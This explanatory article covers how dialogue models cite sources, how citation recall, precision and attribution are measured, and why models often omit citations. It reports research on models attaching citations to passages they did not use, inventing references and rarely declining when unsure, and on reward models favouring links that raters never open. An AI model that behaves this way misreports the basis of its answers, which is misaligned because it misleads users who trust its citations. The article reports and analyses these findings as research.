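# Conversational Quality and Source Citation in Dialogue Models

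## What a sourced conversational answer is and how it is judged

A dialogue model is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then adapt for conversation. Source citation means showing the user where a factual statement in a reply comes from, through a link, a numbered reference or a quotation. Users need a way to check replies because predicted text can be fluent but wrong. Researchers study how to give them one without making the conversation worse.

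Suppose a user asks where the word "philately" comes from. A model could reply, "It's from French. A collector called Georges Herpin came up with it in 1864." This reads well, but the user can only check it by doing their own search. A second model gives the same reply with a link to an encyclopedia page on stamp collecting. The user can open the page but still has to find the relevant line, which may not be there. A third model gives the reply with the name of the page and its exact words, "coined by Georges Herpin in 1864". The user can then compare the claim with the evidence without leaving the conversation. Unless the model also provides the link, however, they have to trust that the quotation is genuine and that the surrounding text doesn't change its meaning.

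### The vocabulary

Researchers use the terms in this field loosely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers and finds that 75% aim to "cite" evidence, 62% to "attribute" and 13% to "quote", with many papers doing more than one. A statement is attributable to a source when "according to this source, the statement holds" is true, whereas a citation is a visible pointer to a source. A cited page may therefore contain nothing relevant to the statement, and a statement with no citation may still be attributable to a page that nobody mentioned.

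Only external-world claims need a source. These are statements that someone could check against one, such as a statement giving Herpin's name or the year 1864. Small talk and opinions don't count, and neither do remarks a model makes on behalf of an invented persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week", an example from *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on its dialogue model of that name. Researchers disagree about whether obvious facts need a source. Google's raters did not look up a claim if three of them already knew it to be true. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, wanted a source for every external-world statement, even that the Pope is Catholic, because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. That rule is reasonable for a search engine, but in a chat it would put a reference on nearly every line.

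Groundedness is the share of replies backed by an authoritative source, counting only replies that make claims about the external world. A reply does not need a visible citation to be grounded. The reply about Herpin cites nothing but still counts, because a rater who searches for support will find it.

Conversational quality is how good a reply is as a turn in a conversation. Google's raters judged whether a reply made sense in context, whether it was specific to that context and whether it was interesting, and the quality score is the average of the three. Perceived utility is a narrower judgement of how useful a rater finds an answer to the question asked, so a good joke can score high on quality and low on utility. Safety needs a separate measure because even a well-sourced answer can break safety objectives, which are rules on what a reply must not do. Developers write these rules and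 use them to label data and to train or filter the model.

### Recall and precision, with numbers

Liu and colleagues score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Here is an invented five-sentence answer with five citations, labeled A to E.

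| Sentence | Citations | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The English word "philately" comes from the French "philatélie". | A, B | A has all of it; B is about coins |
| Georges Herpin coined the French word in 1864, from Greek roots. | C, D | C has Herpin and the year; D has the Greek roots |
| Stamp collecting took off after Britain issued the Penny Black in 1840. | E | E has the stamp and the date, nothing on collecting |
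| Most collectors now trade online. | none | |
| Do you collect stamps yourself? | none | |

The last sentence is a question to the user and needs no support, which leaves four. A fully supports the first, and C and D together fully support the second. The third has partial support and the fourth has none, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

For precision, Liu and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

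where $T_{fs}$ is the number of citations that fully support their statement and $N$ is the number of all citations. $T_{ps}$ counts partial supporters, but only where the citations on that sentence jointly cover all of it and no single one does so alone. A is a full supporter. C and D qualify as partial ones, because a system should not lose marks for combining two pages. B fails, and so does E, whose sentence remains partly unsupported. That gives (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. The harmonic mean of the two scores, called citation F1, is about 55%.

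The useless citation of page B lowers only precision, and the missing citation in the fourth sentence lowers only recall. Evaluators need both numbers because a system that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

The invented answer is close to what real systems produced in early 2023. Liu and colleagues audited four commercial search engines that write their own answers (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences on average, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

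Recall depends on which sentences are counted. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that computes both scores automatically and counts every sentence as needing support. Under this rule, the friendly question at the end of the stamp answer counts as an unsupported sentence, so recall drops to 2/5, or 40%, while precision stays at 60%. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that almost every sentence their systems produced did need a citation, so the rule did little harm there. But it penalizes a chatty dialogue model for conversational sentences that need no citation.

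An answer can also score well on citations and still be poor. Gao and colleagues tried returning the top search result as the answer and citing it. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the fluency score was low because the text was unnaturally long. When they returned only the first two sentences of the result, the citation scores stayed high, but the answers missed much of what the question asked for. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness alongside citation quality.

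### Who decides whether a source supports a claim

All of this arithmetic depends on someone judging whether a page supports a sentence. The usual standard is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. A rater sees the statement in its context, together with the source, and answers two questions. Can you understand all of the information in the statement? Does the source fully support all of it? The statement is attributable only if both answers are yes. The first question is needed because a reply such as "He did, in 1864" can't be checked until the rater knows who "he" is and what he did.

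Human raters are slow and expensive. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) trained raters through repeated practice with feedback and took the majority vote of five. The cost limited them to 1,000 questions. The raters' verdicts are also coarse, since a page that contradicts the claim and a page that doesn't fully support it both count as failures. AttrScore, a scheme described in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), labels those two cases differently. Raters of GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind, also judged whether the reply was plausible.

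AutoAIS, the automated version of AIS, uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For citation checking, the premise is the source and the hypothesis is the generated sentence. Bohnet and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters that outputs a score between 0 and 1, and they treated a score of 0.5 or more as attributable. When a sentence has several citations, Gao and colleagues join the cited passages into one premise.

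Automated scoring is quite reliable for ranking systems. Across the systems that Bohnet and colleagues tested, the correlation between automated and human scores was 0.96. For single answers they found it much lower and more variable, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from any one score. *RARR* (2022), which presents a method for adding sources to finished text, reports a correlation of 0.74 and that the automated judge tended to pass sentences that humans had rejected.

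*TRUE* (2022) compares twelve automated checkers on eleven datasets and shows where their errors come from. In one example, a model was given the passage that contains the Herpin quotation above and wrote that philately "is actually a french word". It is an English word with a French origin, and the three best checkers all missed the difference. Checkers were also less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words. They had trouble with personal remarks too. A reply that began "I've never heard of stamps" and then defined philately correctly failed the check because nothing in the source supported the opening. The researchers read 62 misjudged dialogue replies, and 10 were of this kind. The scoring again penalizes conversational style unless the small talk is removed first.

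The researchers also concluded that the human label was wrong in 35 of 80 cases where all three checkers disagreed with it, but in only 10 of 100 cases in a random sample.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) found that the entailment model used in most of these papers still matched human judgement better than a newer alternative did. But these figures come from 2022 to 2024 and from models far smaller than today's chat systems, so they are a better guide to where automated judging goes wrong than to how often it does so now.

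### How developers train for it

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Google pre-trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words, then collected just 6,400 dialogues, with ratings, to improve its conversational quality. To teach citation this way, developers collect questions with well-sourced answers that people have written or corrected, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model quickly learns the form of a sourced answer, but imitation alone gives it no signal about which of two passable answers is better.

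A reward model supplies that signal. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train the model to give each reply a score $r$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will pick. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so a one-point lead means that A should win about 73% of the time. The reward model also learns the raters' habits. If they like to see links but never open them, it will score replies higher for having links, regardless of what the linked pages contain.

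In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the dialogue model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong in a predictable way: the reward model is only an approximation, and the dialogue model drifts towards odd text that scores well and that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the quantity to maximise is

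$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the reply under the current model, $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Say a reply earns a reward of 2, and training has raised its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 and the net score 1.54. Averaged over many replies, the logarithm becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

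In reranking, also called best-of-n or rejection sampling, the system samples several replies from an unchanged dialogue model, a scoring model rates them, and the user sees the highest-rated one. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automated citation recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision from 72.5% to 81.6%, while correctness barely changed (40.4 to 40.2). The same entailment model both chose the answers and graded their citations, so the scores may overstate the improvement, but human raters also found the citations better. Bohnet and colleagues found partial support for this concern. Choosing sources by automated score improved human ratings, but those ratings were lower than the automated scores would have predicted. Reranking four answers also takes four times the computation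 of generating one.

Developers can use these techniques whether the system searches for sources before or after the model writes its answer. In post-generation attribution, the model writes first, and the system then finds sources and attaches them or revises the answer to agree with them. In retrieval-first citation, the system searches first, and the model writes both the answer and the citations from the retrieved text. Retrieval-first citation is more common. Of the 126 approaches that use outside evidence in the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 58% retrieve before writing and 18% afterwards. In the 2022 comparison by Bohnet and colleagues, human raters judged 65.5% of the best retrieval-first system's answers attributable, compared with 55.6% for the best post-generation system. But the post-generation system matched the reference answers more often, by 49.5% to 41.1%.

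### Cited, supported, true

A citation may not support its claim, and even a supported claim may be false. The citation for the Penny Black sentence in the table does not cover the claim, though the claim may well be true. Suppose a web page wrongly dates Herpin's coinage to 1854, and a model repeats the date with a link to the page. The citation fully supports the claim, so the claim passes AIS even though it is false.

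That gap is deliberate. *TRUE* defines consistency with a source regardless of real-world correctness, because judging truth in general depends on what the judge already knows and believes. Bohnet and colleagues argue similarly that attribution lets the user see the source and decide how far to trust it. This division of labour is sensible, but it protects only users who check the source. A system that reads bad sources can still have high recall and precision, because these measure how accurately it reports its sources.

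Researchers have more recently treated citation faithfulness, which is whether the cited source influenced the answer, as a separate criterion. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and then picked a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and correct citation either way. The difference becomes visible when the model matches its answer to the wrong document, such as one on Berlin's nightlife, because it contains the word "Berlin".

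Recall and precision cannot detect this, and training for correct answers does not seem to fix it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching a reference, with the models they started from. The change in citation faithfulness was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reward did not depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

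## Why dialogue models often answer without citing sources

### A model's weights don't record where a fact came from

A language model that answers from memory relies on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of text, and does not consult any documents. For example, thousands of web pages mention that Britain issued the Penny Black in 1840. Training on each page shifts the weights towards producing that date after those words, but does not record which page caused which change. If a user then asks for a source, the model can only generate a plausible answer.

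Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, blame standard pretraining for the missing link between a fact and its source document, and tried to add that link. They built 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from the first letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for one about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. They continued training a small model (1.1 billion weights) on these documents with the identifiers inserted, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier after each answer. The test questions came from the other half, whose identifiers had appeared in the continued training but not in the fine-tuning.

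The identifier's position mattered a great deal. A single identifier at the start or end of a document worked badly, probably because the model tied it to the whole document and not to any one fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model got 88.8% of the test answers right and named the correct document for 47.3% of those. But this made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document, which makes every answer longer. Documents with more facts were harder to cite, and the documents tested held only a few facts each.

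Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and ordinary web pages, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each document taught their models to cite passages they could repeat word for word, but not facts they had paraphrased or combined. So the researchers generated exercises in which the model answered questions about a document given its title, and others in which it named the title given a fact. Citation precision rose by up to 30.2 percentage points and was still improving when the exercises had reached 16 times the length of the original text. This is encouraging, but training a large model this way would be very expensive. Both teams also restricted the output to identifiers from the training set, which prevented their models from inventing sources but not from picking the wrong one.

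Few researchers have tried to get models to cite sources from memory. Schreieder and colleagues found 25 papers on the subject, and 72% of those only test how well existing models do it.

Another approach is to search the training data after the model has answered, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) do in *OLMoTrace*. Their tool looks for word-for-word matches, which show where the same wording occurs but not where the model learned the fact. It also fails when text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, and it did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), because every new name breaks the match.

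### Invented references

A model can still produce a correct reference from memory. A famous paper's title and author names appear in thousands of bibliographies, so a model can learn them like any other phrase. But recalling a reference does not identify the page from which the model learned the claim, and recall is worse on less familiar topics. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) reports that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

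Six studies measured how often models invent references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for computer science papers, and in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten mostly smaller models for papers in four academic fields. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) and *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) studied medical references, the latter in the intensive care of brain conditions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked the cases they cited, and *NitiBench+* (2026) checked the sections of Thai law cited by 33 models.

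| Study | Share of references invented |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 14.2% (DeepSeek) to 94.9% (Hunyuan); GPT-5 50.9% |
| Naser | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* | 10.2% to 98.4%; 35.3% for the five models released in 2026 |
| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | 28.3% for GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 together |
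| *Who Checks the Citations?* | about 25% (GPT-3.5), 1.2% (GPT-4o in 2024), 6.6% (GPT-5.1) |
| *NitiBench+*, without search | 0 of 6,157 (Claude Fable 5.1); 0.2% (GPT-6.1 Terra) |

These numbers are not comparable, partly because the studies define "invented" differently. Naser counted a reference as invented if no database record matched it closely enough. But 58% of those references narrowly missed the threshold and are probably real papers with a garbled detail, while only 6% resembled no record. With a looser threshold, the range falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The prompts also make models more likely to invent references. Naser asked for at least eight papers. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed 10, 20 or 30, so they describe their rates as a controlled baseline and not an estimate for normal use.

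The Thai result is the strongest evidence that models can cite from memory. However, a statute book is a closed list, and its section numbers are part of the text the model learns. Research papers are a much larger and less orderly set, and new ones keep appearing. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The ChatGPT figures show that newer models aren't always better, although the later versions also cite more cases per document and less famous ones.

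A model that can't search and has a one in three chance of inventing a reference should leave it out. Models rarely do this when someone asks for a reference. Only two of the 26 models in the biomedical study ever declined, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest rate of invented references partly because it answered only about half the time.

### People don't usually cite sources in conversation

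People usually answer questions in forums and chats without citing sources, and a model that learns to predict such text will tend to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A proper test would count the references in different sets of training dialogues and check whether models trained on dialogues with more references cite more.

Naser found that ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 replies to questions that didn't request any. But the appendix shows that the instructions for those questions included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The result shows that models follow instructions, so it doesn't support his conclusion that they never volunteer citations.

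Models also follow instructions to cite sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six models to cite any sources they consulted when answering questions about the news. The share of answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. So an instruction in the prompt mostly overrides whatever habit the models picked up from their training text.

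A prompt can't supply the missing pointer to a source, though. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers changed the key fact in every passage that contained it, then had models answer from the passages. If a model gave the original version of the fact, it must have come from memory. The four largest models tested, with 3 to 14 billion weights, put citations on 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as on answers that did come from the passages. None of those citations could support the answer, since the cited passage now contained a different version of the fact. The samples were small (35 to 70 such answers per model), but the models had clearly learned where a citation goes in a sentence and put one there whether or not they had used the source.

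### Many turns don't need a source

Suppose a user says they have just bought a puppy, and the model replies, "Congratulations! Keep chocolate away from him, because it's poisonous to dogs." The warning needs a source, but the congratulations doesn't, and a model that cited sources for everything would be tiresome to talk to. Researchers disagree about whether obvious facts need a source.

A dialogue model has to decide claim by claim whether it needs outside evidence, but relatively few research systems do this while writing. Schreieder and colleagues classify only 4% of the approaches that use outside evidence as ones where the model decides during the answer whether it needs more. In the more common designs, retrieval is a fixed step before or after writing. That suits question-answering benchmarks, where every prompt is a factual question, but not casual conversation.

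This cause excuses a lot of missing citations in ordinary conversation. It can't excuse them in answers about health or the news.

### Raters may reward flow

Raters can tell immediately whether a reply reads well, but they don't find out later that a date in it was wrong. Training on their ratings could plausibly teach models to write replies that sound good but are harder to check, and people often assume that it does.

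There is little evidence about why dialogue models often answer without citing sources. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) states that preference training penalizes "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed replies, but it cites earlier work for this and doesn't measure the effect itself. Even if this is right, it doesn't by itself explain the missing citations, because a confident reply can also include links.

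There is better evidence that people don't check sources. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) described sources as useful and sometimes crucial, but many admitted they might not take the time to check them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) includes a small user study of nine chat systems, in which people seldom clicked on references or hovered over them. If paid raters behave the same way, their ratings would encourage careless citations rather than missing ones, since people say they like to see sources. Ratings would explain missing citations only if raters also found cited replies less useful, which is a separate question.

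### Searching costs time and money

Searching delays the reply, and the provider pays for both the search and the processing of the extra text. Huang and colleagues add that this expense is unnecessary for the many questions a model can answer from memory. So products often search for some questions and not others, and DeepMind trained its dialogue model Sparrow to choose when to search.

The best data on how often search assistants skip the search come from *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses logs from LMArena, a service that gives the same question to two models so that users can compare the answers. After cleaning, the data contained 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, by 11 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar, all with search available. The logs recorded no page visits for 15.6% of the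 answers overall, with rates of 34% for Gemini, 24% for GPT-4o and 2% for Sonar.

It's hard to say how many of these decisions were bad, since some users will have asked for things that need no sources, such as a poem. But the questions came from the same pool, so a gap as wide as the one between Sonar and Gemini probably reflects how the companies set up their products. They may have done this to save money, but that is a guess, because they publish little about how their systems decide whether to search. Researchers who want sourced answers force search on, as *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) did for ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat.

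Skipping the search saves effort but can lead to invented or inaccessible sources. When *NitiBench+* gave models a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections of law. Some small open models rarely or never used the tool and still invented up to 23.8% of the sections they cited. Strong models also take shortcuts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research agents, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not come up in its searches. Addresses that models recalled this way failed more often than those from search results, either because the page didn't exist or because the site blocked access.

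### Systems read pages without crediting them

Giving a model web pages to read doesn't make it cite them. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard retrieval only adds the text to the prompt, and that the developer has to build the citations separately.

Strauss and colleagues measured an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages in the search log minus the number that the answer cites. They counted a link only if it was in the text of the answer and the page was in the log. This excludes invented links, but they didn't check whether the remaining links supported the claims.

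| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Predicted gap on a standard question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last row allows for differences in topic, length and number of search results. It comes from a statistical model with two parts, the chance that an answer leaves any page uncited and the number of uncited pages when it does:

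$$E[\text{gap}] = P(\text{gap} > 0) \times E[\text{gap} \mid \text{gap} > 0]$$

Gemini has a 70.3% chance of leaving at least one page uncited, so an expected gap of 3.04 means that it leaves out about 4.3 pages when it leaves out any. Sonar almost always leaves some out (99.3%), but only about 3.1 pages. These predictions are for a standard question, which is about current affairs and has five search results. Sonar typically reads twice that many, so the prediction makes its gap look smaller than the medians do.

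GPT-4o's tiny gap is probably an artifact of OpenAI's logs, which seem to list little beyond the pages that the answer cites. Even so, 7% of GPT-4o's citations point to pages that aren't in the log. Gemini's 92% is uncertain because the data come from the interface for software developers rather than Google's own app, and a product that shows its links beside the answer would count as citing nothing. The researchers also treat every logged page as relevant. They care about uncited pages because they want publishers to be paid, but a reader loses nothing if a model opens a useless page and doesn't mention it.

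Some omissions are harmless, such as those in the 40% of answers about games and creative writing that had no citation. But 43.6% of the answers about education also had none, and whether an answer cited a source depended less on the topic than on the model.

Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question to estimate how many extra citations each model version produces for every extra page it visits. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, so visiting ten more pages adds about two citations for the worst version and four or five for the best. Both were Sonar models. The variation among each company's models was nearly eight times the variation between companies, which makes it hard to attribute the omissions to a basic limit of the technology.

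All of these models are now old, and the newer figures measure other things. In the 2026 news test, only 2% to 15% of answers had no link, but the researchers had told the models to cite sources. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users chose to share, most Grok conversations drew on fewer than five sources and most Perplexity ones on one to 20. The collection doesn't show how many pages either system read and left out.

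### Which omissions can change

Developers can train dialogue models to cite sources better by including sourced replies in the conversational data, teaching the model to distinguish factual claims from small talk, and having raters open the links before they score a reply. In principle, training can also teach a model to recall sources from its weights, but so far this has taken huge amounts of extra text for small models, and searching is a more practical way to get a source.

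Product design determines whether a search runs and whether the user sees the pages behind the answer. Missing citations caused by these choices are the easiest to fix, because companies can change the settings without waiting for a better model. Strauss and colleagues also want providers to publish full search logs in a common format. The logs wouldn't add citations, but they would let outsiders see which pages a system read and didn't cite.

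A dialogue model can reasonably omit citations for greetings, opinions, fiction and facts that nobody would look up. A model without search can also reasonably omit a reference it would have to guess, as long as the reply makes clear that it comes from memory.

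## Do citations make answers less useful to readers?

The best-known evidence that citations make answers less useful comes from a study by Liu and colleagues, in which raters found the search engine with the most accurate citations the least useful. Later experiments suggest that readers like citations, even irrelevant ones, but find an answer less useful when its text sticks too closely to its sources.

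### Four search engines and one correlation

Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues asked each of the four search engines they audited 1,450 questions. These included old Google searches, how-to queries, debate topics, new posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. For each answer, one of 34 paid raters scored its fluency and perceived utility out of five, then checked its citations against the cited pages. Three people rated each answer in a sample of 250, and pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time.

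| | Perceived utility | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overlap with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

The last column is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much wording a sentence shares with the passage that supports it.

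The correlation between utility and precision is −0.96, close to the −1 of a perfect inverse relationship. But it is based on only four data points, one average per engine, and two unrelated quantities would show a correlation this strong roughly one time in 20 with so few points. The best and worst utility scores are also only 0.28 points apart. The result also depends on which citation score is used. In the same table, the correlation between utility and recall is −0.53, and it changes to +0.96 when YouChat is left out.

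Liu and colleagues think the cause is copying. A web page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. For an essay question on whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use. An engine that writes more freely can address the question better, but it is more likely to make claims that its sources don't support.

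This is plausible, but the positive correlation that supports it depends entirely on Bing Chat. Across all four engines, those that copied more had higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80. Without Bing Chat, the correlation is −0.41, and perplexity.ai copied the least of the remaining three and had the highest precision.

The scores for different kinds of question are also evidence against a trade-off. When a Google search had a short answer in Wikipedia, the engines averaged 4.62 for utility and 77.4% for precision. When Wikipedia had only a longer passage, they averaged 4.55 and 74.8%, and when it had no answer, 4.52 and 73.5%. Some questions are easier to answer and to cite, so this doesn't disprove the trade-off, but it does mean that good citations and useful answers can go together.

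These scores are out of date, and audits of 2025 and 2026 assistants are a better guide to accuracy. No one seems to have directly replicated the correlation on newer systems. The correlation is a good reason to look for a trade-off, but weak evidence that one exists.

### Fluency in a dialogue

A dialogue model has to follow both the conversation and its sources. *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Aksitov, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these goals compete, using three sizes of Google's PaLM language model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The models wrote the next reply in each of 100 conversations from QReCC, a collection of factual dialogues. The prompts varied in whether they included the earlier conversation, the passage with the answer, extra passages and written instructions.

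The researchers used human ratings of 400 replies to develop automated scoring for the rest. They measured fluency by using PaLM to rate whether a reply made sense in context, and they used an entailment model to rate attribution. At first, the entailment model agreed with the human raters only 75% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common rating. Comparing the reply with two sentences of evidence at a time, rather than the whole passage, raised agreement to 87%.

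Larger models did better on both fluency and attribution. Making word choice less random helped about as much as moving up one model size, also without sacrificing either.

Aksitov and colleagues also conclude that giving a model several search results instead of one raises attribution and lowers fluency. They base this on a simulation in which the largest model's prompt had a fixed length, so each sentence of evidence they added replaced some of the conversation, starting with the oldest turns. The prompts ranged from the whole conversation with no evidence to all the evidence without even the user's question. Unsurprisingly, the model's replies made less sense as they removed more of the conversation. When the researchers gave the model two or three passages and the full conversation, they mostly found no systematic trade-off, which they put down to the prompts having different lengths.

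So the answers lost fluency because the conversation was missing from the prompt. PaLM could handle only about 2,000 word pieces. Current models accept far longer prompts, which should make this form of the trade-off matter much less.

The test also covers only part of conversational quality. A sensible reply in QReCC is nearly always a factual one, so replies that make sense also tend to follow the evidence. Aksitov and colleagues note that in casual chat a reply could be engaging without depending on evidence. They didn't measure whether replies were interesting, which seems to be the quality most likely to suffer when a model keeps to its sources.

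Their recipe for getting good replies from a small model relies on reranking:

1. Fetch enough search results that the right passage is almost certainly among them.
2. Work out how many of those passages fit into one prompt.
3. Have the small model write replies from one passage at a time, then two, and so on up to that limit, using every passage at each stage.
4. Throw out the replies that don't make sense.
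5. Return the remaining reply with the best attribution score.

With six search results and room for three in a prompt, step 3 takes at least 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 replies for a single turn. The researchers tested the last two steps with seven different prompts per conversation, and the 8-billion-parameter model's reranked replies scored about as well as ordinary replies from the 540-billion-parameter model. But they did not test the whole recipe, and every prompt contained the right passage. They also used the same scores to pick the replies and to grade them. The recipe still needs a judge that takes less compute than PaLM's largest version to decide whether a small model's reply makes sense.

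Reranking did expose a small trade-off. Skipping step 4 and choosing on attribution alone gave slightly better-supported replies that made less sense.

### From quotation to free synthesis

A fairer test of the copying explanation would keep the evidence the same and change only how closely the answer follows it. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, did this with five types of answer. Suppose a user asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. A quoted answer gives four quotations about the films and directors and leaves the reader to work out the conclusion. A paraphrased answer gives the same facts in new words. An entailed answer gives the conclusion that follows logically from the sources, which here is "no" because one director is Argentine and the other British. At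 the extremes, an extractive output shows only passages from the sources, as a search engine does, and an abstractive answer can add claims that none of the sources support.

The 480 questions were ordinary Google searches, searches that asked for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, questions whose answers combine facts from several pages, and requests for medical advice. GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers to each, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer as the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions. Thirty-one raters scored perceived utility from 1 to 3 without seeing the citation markers, so the scores reflect the text alone. Raters also judged the citations and were timed as they checked each sentence.

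| Type of answer | Perceived utility | Citation quality | Time to check a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Lowest | Each passage is its own source | |
| Quoted | Much higher | Precision 95–100% | 1 (baseline) |
| Paraphrased | Slightly higher again | Precision 95–100% | More than 1.4 |
| Entailed | Clearly higher again | Precision 95–100%, recall above 75% | Longer still |
| Abstractive | High | Precision 95–100%, recall much lower | Up to 3 in some systems |

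Worledge and colleagues report a total gain in utility of up to 200%. On a scale from 1 to 3, that would mean going from the lowest mark to the highest, so they presumably rescaled the marks first. Either way, people find an answer more useful when it leaves them less work to do.

Precision barely changed, though, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate citations make answers less useful. The researchers attribute this to their method of choosing the quotations first and writing the answer from them. Their definition of precision is also more lenient than the 2023 audit's, because a citation counts if it supports any claim in the sentence.

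Recall did fall, and checking took longer. An abstractive answer contains unsupported claims by design, and a reader who checks a reworded sentence has to decide whether it means the same thing as the source. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) raises the related concern that fluent replies blur the boundary between generated text and outside evidence. Quotation marks show readers which words come from a source.

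Rewording alone added over 40% to the checking time, but for medical questions and those that combined several facts, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones. Entailed answers, which could leave things out and draw conclusions, were more useful for these questions. To explain how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer needed nine quotations, including one about the needle in the testing device, while the entailed answer took four sentences. Rewording did help with explanations for third-graders, where the original language was too difficult.

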